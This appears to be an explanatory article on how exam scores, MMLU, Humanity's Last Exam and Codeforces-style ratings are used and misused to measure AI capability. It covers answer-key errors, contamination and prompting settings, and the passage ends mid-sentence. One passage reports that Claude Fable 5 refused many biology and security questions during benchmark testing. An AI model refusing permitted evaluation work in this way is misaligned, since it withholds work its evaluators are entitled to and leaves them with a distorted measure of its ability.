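# Exam scores and Codeforces ratings as measures of AI capability

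## What exam scores and contest ratings are, and what is claimed from them

Exam scores and contest ratings are among the most widely quoted measures of what AI language models can do. A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. After further training, it can answer questions and write essays and computer code. Since about 2020, developers have given these models tests written for people, including school and university exams, licensing exams for doctors and lawyers, and programming contests. They publish the results as a percentage of correct answers, a position among human test-takers, or a rating like a chess player's.

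Such results are easy to understand because most readers know roughly what passing a bar exam involves, but they know it from experience with people. A person who passes has usually studied law for years and can do many things the exam doesn't test. We can't assume the same of a program with the same score, so inferring its ability from the score requires separate evidence.

### Three kinds of test

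MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), is a collection of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, a test for entry to graduate school. In one physics question, a dropped ball accelerates downward at 9.8 m/s². The test-taker must choose what its acceleration would be just after being thrown downward instead, with no air resistance. The options are 9.8 m/s², more, less, or impossible to say without the speed of the throw. The answer is 9.8 m/s², because only gravity acts on the ball after it leaves the hand. The score is based on 14,079 of the questions, with at least 100 in each subject. Random guessing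 scores about 25%.

Professional exams usually mix formats. The Uniform Bar Exam, a US licensing exam for lawyers, is scored out of 400 and has 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two practical tasks, such as writing a memo from a file of documents. MMLU's law questions are similar to the multiple-choice part. One asks whether a salesman can recover damages from a homeowner after he ignores a no-trespassing sign, drives up to the house and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. The correct answer is that he can if the owner was responsible for the charge, and the three wrong options each rely on a plausible but mistaken defence or exception. An essay question describes a similar situation but gives no options. The candidate has to identify the legal issues, state the rules and apply them, and a grader marks the answer.

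Codeforces is a website that runs regular programming contests. Contestants typically get about two hours to solve a set of problems of rising difficulty. They submit programs, which the site runs on hidden test inputs, and a solution normally counts only if it gives the right output for every input within time and memory limits. In one of the site's oldest and easiest problems, the program receives the weight of a watermelon in whole kilograms and must determine whether the melon can be split into two parts that each weigh an even number of kilograms. A program that answers yes for every even weight looks right but fails, because a two-kilogram melon can only be split into one and one. After the contest, the site ranks everyone and raises or lowers each contestant's rating depending on whether they placed better or worse than expected from their earlier rating.

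### From a model's answers to a statement about ability

A headline number is the result of several steps, as in OpenAI's test of its model GPT-4 on the bar exam. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote separate prompts for multiple-choice and free-response questions, collected the model's answers, and combined the marks using each exam's published method. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam, which OpenAI estimated was at about the 90th percentile. From this and similar results, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 shows "human-level performance" on most of the exams it tried.

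A model's answers depend on elicitation settings, the evaluator's choices that affect what the model writes. These include the wording of the prompt, the amount of reasoning allowed, access to tools such as a calculator or a search engine, the number of attempts, and the rule for picking one of them. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 a line naming the subject, up to five solved questions (a method called few-shot prompting), and then the question itself. They took whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable as its answer. GPT-3 scored 43.9% this way and moderately lower, about 37.7%, without the solved questions.

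The way refusals are counted can greatly change an exam score. For *Claude Fable 5*, the testing company Vals AI tested the 2026 Anthropic model of that name. The model refused many questions on biology and computer security, and Vals AI gave those questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the older model's answers are included, and 55.56% when every refusal is marked wrong. Neither score is a clean measure of how much science Fable 5 knows, because the first includes another model's answers and the second counts refusals as ignorance.

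A raw score also depends on contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. Like a student who has seen the paper beforehand, a model can then score well without the ability the exam is meant to measure. OpenAI found that a minority of the exam problems had appeared in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI rescored each exam without those problems and reported the lower of the two results. MMLU is inherently at risk because its questions came from the open web, although Hendrycks and colleagues noted that most came from files or sites that keep questions and answers on separate pages.

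The percentile for a raw score is the share of a chosen group of test-takers, the reference population, who scored lower. Choosing a different group can change the percentile a lot, and other researchers have disputed GPT-4's 90th percentile on this ground. Percentiles can also be coarse. GPT-4 got the top grade of 5 on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American pupils take for college credit. About 15% of candidates get a 5, so OpenAI could only report a range from the 85th to the 100th percentile.

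Contests use ratings instead. The difference between two contestants' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely each is to beat the other. Equal ratings mean even chances, and a gap of 400 points makes the higher-rated contestant roughly a ten-to-one favourite. A rating therefore describes a contestant relative to a pool of rivals, and a model that has never entered a contest has no rating until someone estimates one.

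The last step is to infer an ability, such as legal reasoning, from the percentile or rating. Testing specialists call the ability a construct, because nobody can observe it directly, and they use the term construct validity for how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of it. An example from Hendrycks and colleagues shows how a question can fail to measure its construct. GPT-3 could state the order of operations in arithmetic, including that brackets come first, but gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. It would have earned a mark on an exam question about the rule, but a teacher would have been wrong to take that mark as a sign that it could do the arithmetic.

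Good evidence for one step of the argument adds little support for the next. A careful contamination check supports the 298-point score but has no bearing on whether the comparison group was the right one. Even a perfect comparison group would not show that the exam captures what lawyers do.

### Four claims

People who cite a test result may mean any of four things by it, and they often switch from one meaning to another within a sentence.

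The most modest claim made from an exam score is that the model can answer questions on the exam's syllabus. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. If the answer key is sound and the model had not memorised the questions, it can answer most multiple-choice questions of this kind in the subjects MMLU covers. Even this is useful to know, for instance for someone building a revision tool.

Scores are also used to claim that one model is better than another. This claim depends on whether both models worked under comparable conditions, not on how people score. In the original MMLU results, UnifiedQA scored 48.9%, five points more than GPT-3, with 11 billion adjustable parameters against GPT-3's 175 billion. But UnifiedQA had been trained further on other sets of questions and answers, and GPT-3 had not, so the five-point lead does not show that UnifiedQA knew more. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably concluded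 that such training helps.

Scores are also used to claim how a model ranks among people. On MMLU, that rank depends almost entirely on which people the model is compared with. GPT-3 beat workers without special training recruited through Amazon's online job market Mechanical Turk, who scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert level at about 89.8%, using the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile where they could find it and an educated guess where they could not. GPT-3 scored less than half of that. Both comparisons are correct, so a headline writer could have chosen either "better than humans" or "far below humans".

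The most ambitious claim is that the model could do the job of a lawyer or programmer. OpenAI did not claim this for GPT-4, and in the same sentence that announced the bar exam result, it described the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". The tests leave out parts of these jobs. A bar exam question supplies all the relevant facts, whereas a lawyer has to get them from a client. A Codeforces problem comes with an exact specification and an automatic check, and programmers seldom have either at work.

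Some of these claims can hold without others. GPT-4's estimated Codeforces rating was 392, against 260 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was the better programmer of the two by this measure, but both were below the 5th percentile of human contestants.

### Headline scores from 2020 to 2026

MMLU was very hard for models when it appeared in 2020. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would give, and the largest scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", but it did not stay hard for long. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, and in March 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, within four points of the paper's estimate for experts.

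GPT-4 did much worse at programming. Its Codeforces rating was 392, and it solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Anyone judging GPT-4 by its bar exam result alone would have badly overestimated its programming ability.

That gap has since closed. In February 2026 Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) listed an Elo rating of 2887 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from the problems of Codeforces and two other competitions, up from 2439 for the previous model. The progress from 392 to 2887 was certainly very large, but the two ratings come from different problems, so the difference between them measures it only roughly.

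By late 2026 the leading laboratories had mostly stopped including the original tests in their announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, lists neither MMLU nor Codeforces in its results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from the same month, omits both from its summary of capability results and includes MMLU only in a multilingual version, in a section on other languages. Laboratories have been more likely to keep reporting two newer exam-style tests, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects.

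| Developer and model | Date | MMLU | Codeforces problems | Newer exam-style tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None | None | GPQA Diamond 96.0%; Humanity's Last Exam 57.2% with tools |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Multilingual version only | None | Humanity's Last Exam 60.9% without tools, 65.0% with tools |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Multilingual version only, 92.6% | Part of LiveCodeBench Pro, rating 2887 | GPQA Diamond 94.3%; Humanity's Last Exam 44.4% without tools |

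The most likely reason for dropping MMLU is saturation, meaning that the top models all score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond is also nearing saturation. The six models that OpenAI compares on it score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven of its 198 questions.

Long practical assignments have taken the place of exam scores and contest ratings in model announcements. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, presents its model as "a new standard for professional work", and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists OpenAI's evidence, which includes multistep office tasks, scientific work and legal assignments. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with finished pieces of work, such as a machine-checkable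 version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks models by an index of ten tests, which include neither MMLU nor Codeforces. Developers who publish results on practical assignments are arguing that a model can do the job much more directly than they could with an exam score.

Published scores still depend on the settings used in testing. OpenAI reports the best score its model reached at any level of reasoning effort, while Anthropic usually runs its model at maximum effort and averages five trials. A difference of a point or two between their published figures may come from these settings alone.

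Older tests are still in use. Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B*, the page for one of Google's freely downloadable models, lists scores on MMLU Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. The scores range from 60.0% for the smallest model in the family to 85.2% for the largest, so the test still distinguishes between models of this size. Vals AI also runs MMLU Pro, along with LiveCodeBench, which draws on programming contests, and problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.78% on LiveCodeBench and 72.25% on the Olympiad problems.

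Google also still uses Codeforces. For *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), Google DeepMind gave its model one attempt at each of 222 problems of medium difficulty or above, taken from contests held between April and October 2025. It computed the result itself instead of entering the model in contests.

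## Choosing the questions and checking the answer key

The students who assembled MMLU collected its questions from free online sources. Those listed by Hendrycks and colleagues include practice questions for medical and graduate-school exams, questions from undergraduate courses, and questions from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. The professional psychology section uses practice questions for a licensing exam, and the high-school psychology section uses questions like those in Advanced Placement exams.

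Free questions made a test of 57 subjects affordable, but they also meant that the mix of questions depended on what was available. MMLU has 1,534 test questions on professional law and 100 on college chemistry, which probably reflects what was online more than the importance of either subject. Copying a question can also leave out information it needs. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found an econometrics question about "equation 16" that doesn't include the equation. They also found that test-takers have to guess that the law questions are based on US law.

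### What a four-option question can test

Four-option questions can test more than recall. One of MMLU's medical questions describes a man with low blood calcium after surgeons removed his thyroid and tied off several vessels in his neck. It asks which damaged vessel explains the low calcium. The test-taker has to work back to the parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium, and then to the artery that supplies them. But as in the bar exam, the question supplies the relevant facts. A doctor would have to suspect the problem, order the blood test and think of the cause unprompted.

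*JFinBench* (2026), a test built from recent Japanese certification exams in finance, includes both formats. One accounting question gives four statements about company audits and asks which two are correct, with the six possible pairs as options. A candidate who knows one statement is false can rule out three of the six pairs. A tax question describes an estate, with diagrams of plots of land, and asks for the inheritance tax each heir owes, with the working. There are no options to eliminate, and the grader marks each blank separately, which also shows where the calculation went wrong.

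Multiple-choice options can raise a model's score a lot. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) removed the options from two tests, had models write their own answers, and had another model compare these with the key. On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by over 20%, and the best model scored about 60%. Some models' rankings also changed. A model is therefore likely to do worse on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. The method doesn't suit every exam, because some questions are too vague or have several correct answers without the options. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions for this reason.

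### Errors in MMLU's answer key

For MMLU-Redux, their audit of MMLU, Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. The experts searched for each question's original source and compared the answer there with MMLU's. If they found no source, they looked for evidence in textbooks and on government websites. They then checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key marked that option.

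| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | The question depends on missing information |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | A copying error splits one option into two |
| No correct option | 0.62% | The correct option disappeared when someone cut five options to four |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | Two options mean the same thing |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | The key gives B as C |

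The total is 6.49%, but the faults are spread unevenly across subjects. The experts found no faults in nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, but found faults in 57% of the virology questions, 26% of those on logical fallacies and 25% of those in college chemistry. In virology, the answer key was wrong for 33 of the 100 questions, often on simple points such as the description of a pandemic, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the answers were copied incorrectly. Some college chemistry questions ran over several lines in the original, and in MMLU part of the question became option A and the real option D was lost.

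The experts did not always agree. Three of them annotated the same questions in five of the worst subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.92 for college chemistry but only 0.67 for virology, so the 57% for virology is less certain than the 25% for chemistry.

Gema and colleagues also compared ten leading models' scores on all questions with their scores on sound questions only, and reported large changes in rank. I put little weight on these changes.

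In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to joint first among the ten models compared. Its reported rise from 16th starts from its rank among all the models on a public leaderboard. Only 43 sound virology questions remained, and every model got between 37 and 40 of them right, so one or two questions could reorder the whole group. GPT-4's reported fall from 91% to 43% in human sexuality can't be right, because a model that scored 91% made so few mistakes that it must have at least 85% on the sound questions.

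### How wrong keys limit the score

If a share *e* of the answer keys is wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 1 − *e*. In MMLU, wrong keys and questions with no correct option add up to about 2% of questions, which alone lowers the ceiling to about 98%. Other faults may or may not lower a perfect test-taker's score. If two options are correct, for example, the test-taker might happen to choose the one in the key. Losing the mark on every faulty question would lower the score to 93.5%, so the real ceiling lies between 93.5% and 98%.

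| Questions | Wrong key or no correct option | Any fault | Perfect test-taker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU | 2.0% | 6.5% | 93.5–98.0% |
| Virology | 37% | 57% | 43–63% |
| College chemistry | 23% | 25% | 75–77% |
| Professional law | 2% | 18% | 82–98% |

The best of the ten models scored 60% in virology, which is close to the most that a perfect test-taker could expect. On the sound questions, the same models scored 86% to 93%. A virology score of 80% would be suspicious, because a model could only reach it by giving many of the wrong answers in the key.

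When scores are near the maximum, a model can outscore a better one by matching errors in the answer key. If a share *e* of the keys are wrong, and a model answers a share *a* of the soundly keyed questions correctly and matches a share *m* of the wrong keys, its score is *a*(1 − *e*) + *me*. With *e* at 2%, a model with *a* = 97% that matches a tenth of the wrong keys scores 95.3%, while a model with *a* = 96% that matches nine tenths of them scores 95.9%. Matching wrong keys can add at most *e* to a lead, so at this error rate a three-point lead must come at least partly from more correct answers to the soundly keyed questions.

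A model can match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as its writer or by having memorised the key. Gema and colleagues saw a possible sign of memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where some models did as well or better on faulty questions than on sound ones. But most of the faulty questions in these two subjects have several correct options, so a model can often match the key without having seen it.

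Bad keys may lower every model's score more than they change the ranking. For *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 keys without seeing other models' answers, and 125 of its objections stood after review. Dropping those 125 questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points. The ranking changed only for two versions of DeepSeek V4, which had been tied and ended up 0.3 points apart. No clinician had checked the 125 objections, so the number of bad keys is uncertain.

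### Finding bad keys

Few evaluators can afford 14 experts, but they can use models' answers to decide which keys to check by hand. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in the two other multiple-choice exams it checked. The other questions it reviewed were hard, or depended on an image or another question that the models couldn't see.

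Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a more elaborate method on about 21,000 questions and the answers of 114 models. They modelled the probability that a model's answer matches the key as

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) · σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, *c* is the probability of matching the key by guessing, and *d* is the probability that an extremely strong model matches it. For a hard question with a correct key, *d* should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and ranked the questions by how much better the second version fitted.

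Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong keys. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key did almost as well, at 91.5%, so a small team loses little by using this simpler method. In both cases, though, GPT-5.4 judged whether a key was wrong, using assessments from several strong models. Neither method would catch an error that all strong models share.

Models disagreeing with an answer key is not enough reason to change it. *From Small to Large* had 94 questions on which none of the twelve models gave the key's answer and at least eight gave the same other answer. The auditor's objection to the key stood in only 59 of them.

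Grading can go wrong even when the answer key is correct. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats grading faults as a separate category, in which the scoring program rejects a correct answer because of its format. Evaluators should therefore read some of the answers that the program marked wrong.

### Answering without the question

A model can also earn marks without the knowledge a question was meant to test. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives an example from a school science test. The question asks what best demonstrates a reaction that releases heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and correctly chose the engine, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the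 engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

An evaluator can find out how often this works by running the whole test with the questions hidden. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, kept the usual format, including the solved examples, but showed only the options. They gave 0.25 marks, the average result of a guess, to any reply that wasn't a valid letter. They then compared each score with what a model would get by always choosing the most common letter in the key. Four models on three tests beat that comparison score in 11 of 12 cases.

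Memorised answers could have produced the same result, so the researchers also tested the models with the options left blank, or with the correct answer as all four options. Only a model that remembered the letter of the correct answer could do well on these versions, and none did much better than the comparison score. This check can miss a model that memorised the options in a different order.

Six models in the 2025 study scored between 39% and 49% on MMLU when they saw only the answer options and reasoned before answering. Guessing would score 25%. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it reached 39%.

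Subtracting these figures from a model's normal score would be wrong, since a model that can answer without the question may still use it when it is there. Some ways of answering without it also take knowledge of the subject, such as working out the missing question from the options. Models in the 2025 study often tried to do this. On MMLU, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning 77% of the time when the model then chose the right answer, and 13% of the time when it chose a wrong one.

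*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) tested whether model rankings depend on the shortcut of answering from the options alone. It added questions on which a model would lose marks if it ignored the question, and found that the ranking did not depend mainly on the shortcut. A high options-only score is therefore a good reason to rewrite the options, but not a strong reason to throw out a comparison between models.

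### MMLU-Pro

By mid-2024 MMLU was close to saturation. More than a year after GPT-4 scored 86.4%, most leading models still scored between 86% and 87%. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) blamed this partly on faulty questions, which they thought had capped scores at about that level. The MMLU-Redux figures don't support this, because they imply a ceiling of at least 93.5%. Later models have also passed 90%.

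Wang and colleagues made MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by first removing 5,886 questions that more than four of eight small models answered correctly. They then added questions from a science website and two other collections, and had GPT-4 Turbo write more wrong options so that each question had up to ten options in total. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, and guessing earns about 10%. GPT-4o beat GPT-4 Turbo by one point on MMLU but by nine on MMLU-Pro, 72.6% to 63.7%. MMLU-Pro separates models better, but its scores don't measure how much of a syllabus a model knows, since most of the easy questions are gone.

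Some of the extra options were marked wrong but were actually correct. Reviewers found 1,953 such options among the MMLU questions, along with 350 wrong answers in the answer key. They removed the mislabeled options, which is one reason 17% of the questions have fewer than ten. Some errors remained, and Land and Bikel found them again in later tests that reuse MMLU-Pro's questions.

Machine-written wrong options can also be easier to spot. Without seeing the questions, Chandak and colleagues' small model scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, four times the guessing rate, but only about one and a half times the guessing rate on MMLU. To reduce the problem, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger recommend that test writers produce right and wrong options in the same way.

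MMLU-Pro is now getting worse at separating strong models too. Even Gemma 4, which is free to download, scores 85.2%, well above GPT-4o's leading score two years earlier.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* consists of difficult questions written by experts. The organisers tried each question on leading models and discarded short-answer questions that a model got right (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers did not have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

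Discarding the questions that models can answer keeps the test hard, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 100 questions, five of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 76 of the 95 sound ones. The organisers discard those 76 and keep the other 19, along with all five faulty questions, because the models' correct answers don't match the keys. This filtering raises the error rate from 5% to 21%.

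The research organisation FutureHouse checked 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, using outside experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the rest depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*). FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

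In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation for the answer, which doesn't affect the score, so fewer than 1,143 answers changed. Some corrections are also debatable. One question concerns a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The test-taker has to say how often a model would accept its own drafts if it did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two jobs. The revised answer is "always", which is correct in theory, but an engineer might prefer the original.

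The corrections raised scores considerably without changing the order of the seven models in the published results.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |

These figures cover only the questions without images. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the questions whose wording or key the reviewers had changed, and 7.8 points on the whole exam. Dividing the second gain by the first suggests that the changed questions make up about a quarter of the exam. A perfect test-taker who was marked wrong on all of them would score about 74% on the original version. The actual maximum is probably higher, because some changes only fixed notation and Gemini 3 Pro got 19% of these questions right before they were changed.

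Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools in September 2026, which is much closer to that range. If Anthropic used the original questions, a good part of the model's apparent mistakes may be errors in the exam.

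## Setting the conditions under which the model answers

After choosing the questions and checking the answer key, an evaluator must choose the elicitation settings, which are the conditions under which the model answers. These range from the wording of the prompt to the method of extracting an answer from the model's output, and they serve the same purpose as the time limit and list of permitted items that an exam board sets for people. Depending on the test, the settings can change a score by less than one point or by more than 80 points.

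### GPT-4's exam procedure

For most of the multiple-choice exams it gave GPT-4, OpenAI obtained a practice paper and a held-out paper. Staff tried out prompts and settings on the practice paper, then ran the model once on the held-out paper and reported that score. Trying many prompts on the held-out paper and reporting the best result would have inflated the score, because some prompts do better by chance.

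The prompt started with solved questions from a similar exam (five for art history), each with an explanation followed by the answer. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for the new question and chose a letter. OpenAI set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 0.3. At 0 a model nearly always takes the most probable next word, and higher values give more varied text. OpenAI ran essays and other free-response questions at 0.6 with no practice round, because human grading took too long to repeat.

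OpenAI also listed where it had departed from this plan. It had no practice paper for a biology olympiad or for a set of medical self-assessment questions, so it reused the method it had worked out on Advanced Placement biology. A bug cut off the model's answers on two school mathematics contests, the AMC 10 and AMC 12, so OpenAI fixed it and reran both. Because of mismatched code, some runs took the answer letter directly from the model's explanation, while others asked for it in a separate step. OpenAI thought this made little difference.

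The score from one run of a short exam depends a lot on chance. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice sections before and after training it on human feedback. The averages were almost equal, at 73.7% and 74.0%, but scores on single exams rose or fell by up to 13 points, with much of this change probably due to chance. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, so the rise in GPT-4's score from 20% to 32% came from three more correct answers.

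### Wording, solved examples and the order of the options

The solved examples that helped GPT-3 on MMLU partly serve to show the answer format, which mattered a lot for early models that could only continue a text. Later models can follow instructions, but they don't always copy the format of the examples. Claude 3 was given five solved questions that each ended in a single letter, and it still replied in full sentences until the testers added an instruction to answer with only a letter.

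In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang describe HELM MMLU, a public leaderboard from Stanford. They built it because developers were publishing MMLU scores from different prompts, often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the test. For example, Google had reported 71.8% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, while an outside team that also used five solved examples got 65.22%. Mai and Liang gave every model the same five examples in each subject, ran the whole test, and published every prompt and answer.

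| Model | Developer's MMLU score | HELM score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 73.5% | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 82.4% | −4.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.6% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5% | 79.3% | −0.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.6% | 77.8% | +0.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3% | 66.1% | +1.8 |

All eight models available only through a company's servers scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 downloadable models scored half a point higher on average. Developers of the closed models may have used prompts that suited the models better, and for at least GPT-4 and PaLM 2, they had tested versions that outsiders couldn't get. The gap was large enough to change rankings. Claude 2.1 led Mixtral 8x22B by 0.9 points in the developers' figures but trailed it by 4.3 on HELM.

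Even HELM could not use an identical prompt for every model. Mai and Liang had to rewrite the prompts for Claude 2 because Anthropic's servers rejected any that did not follow the company's dialogue format. Using the same prompt for every model is also not necessarily fair, because it can suit one model better than another.

The order of the options can matter too, although the best recent measurement comes from a survey question rather than an exam. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) covers a question from a US election study about how closely people follow politics. Reversing the options lowered the share of people who chose a given answer by about 4.4 percentage points. It lowered the share by 10.6 points for a Mistral model and 0.3 for an OpenAI model, and raised it by 0.5 for a Qwen model. Because a survey question has no correct answer, position may affect a model's answer more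 than it would in an exam. If a model favours the first option when it is unsure, it will score higher on an exam where that option is often correct and lower on one where it rarely is. An evaluator can check for this effect by running the exam again with the options shuffled.

### Reasoning before the answer

In December 2023 Google announced an MMLU score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra and compared it with GPT-4's 86.4%. GPT-4 had seen five solved examples and answered directly. Gemini Ultra had reasoned through each question many times, and the majority answer counted if enough of the attempts agreed. Mai and Liang point out that Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4, when it also saw five examples and answered directly. The different method therefore raised its score by 6.3 points, more than the 3.6-point lead Google announced.

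Evaluators used to get this written reasoning, or chain of thought, by asking for it or by showing examples that contained it. Current models reason by default, and evaluators choose a level of effort instead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of that choice. The test, from Google DeepMind, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in 136 groups of four close variants. The main score is the estimated share of groups in which a model would answer all four variants correctly on four attempts each.

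Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on this measure at low effort and 67.6% at maximum effort. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort, with 78% of that gain already present at low effort. These gains are larger than an ordinary exam score would show, because one wrong answer in sixteen fails the whole group.

The benefit of higher effort depends on the kind of question and on the model. Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about images. GPT-6 Astra lost 2.5 points at low effort, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost between 18 and 20. Comparing two models at low effort may therefore lower one model's score much more than the other's.

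### Tools, web access and memory

A calculator removes arithmetic slips, and a search engine supplies facts the model lacks. Tools raised Claude Fable 5.1's score on Humanity's Last Exam by about four points. If an exam has been published, a model with web access may also find the answer key. A score obtained with tools measures the model and its tools together, so a fair comparison with people would have to let them use the same tools.

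The software around a model also determines what information is kept from one step to the next. This hardly matters for a single exam question, but it largely determines scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions, and scores higher for using fewer of them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under one test setup and 100% under another.

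ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort under two setups. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. With the provider adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
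| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort changed the score by 45 points in the standard setup and by about three with the adapter. So a setting's effect in one setup can't be used to correct scores from another. The 99.9% is also the highest of six close results, so part of its lead may be luck.

The harness, the software surrounding the model, is unlikely to explain all of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness for it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of the older GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed histories. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still about 60 points below Astra's. Astra's results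 come from different games, but a gap that large is hard to explain without a better model.

Mixing the two setups exaggerates progress. ARC Prize's results table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, without naming the setup for either. The first score comes from the standard setup, and the second matches the score with the adapter. Under the standard setup alone, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The setup can also change which model ranks higher. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% in the standard setup, according to Faisal, but trails it by 97.72% to 100% in the table.

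### Several attempts at each question

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, and every attempt is independent of the others. With one attempt it scores 70% on average. If it makes five attempts and the majority answer counts, it needs at least three correct ones:

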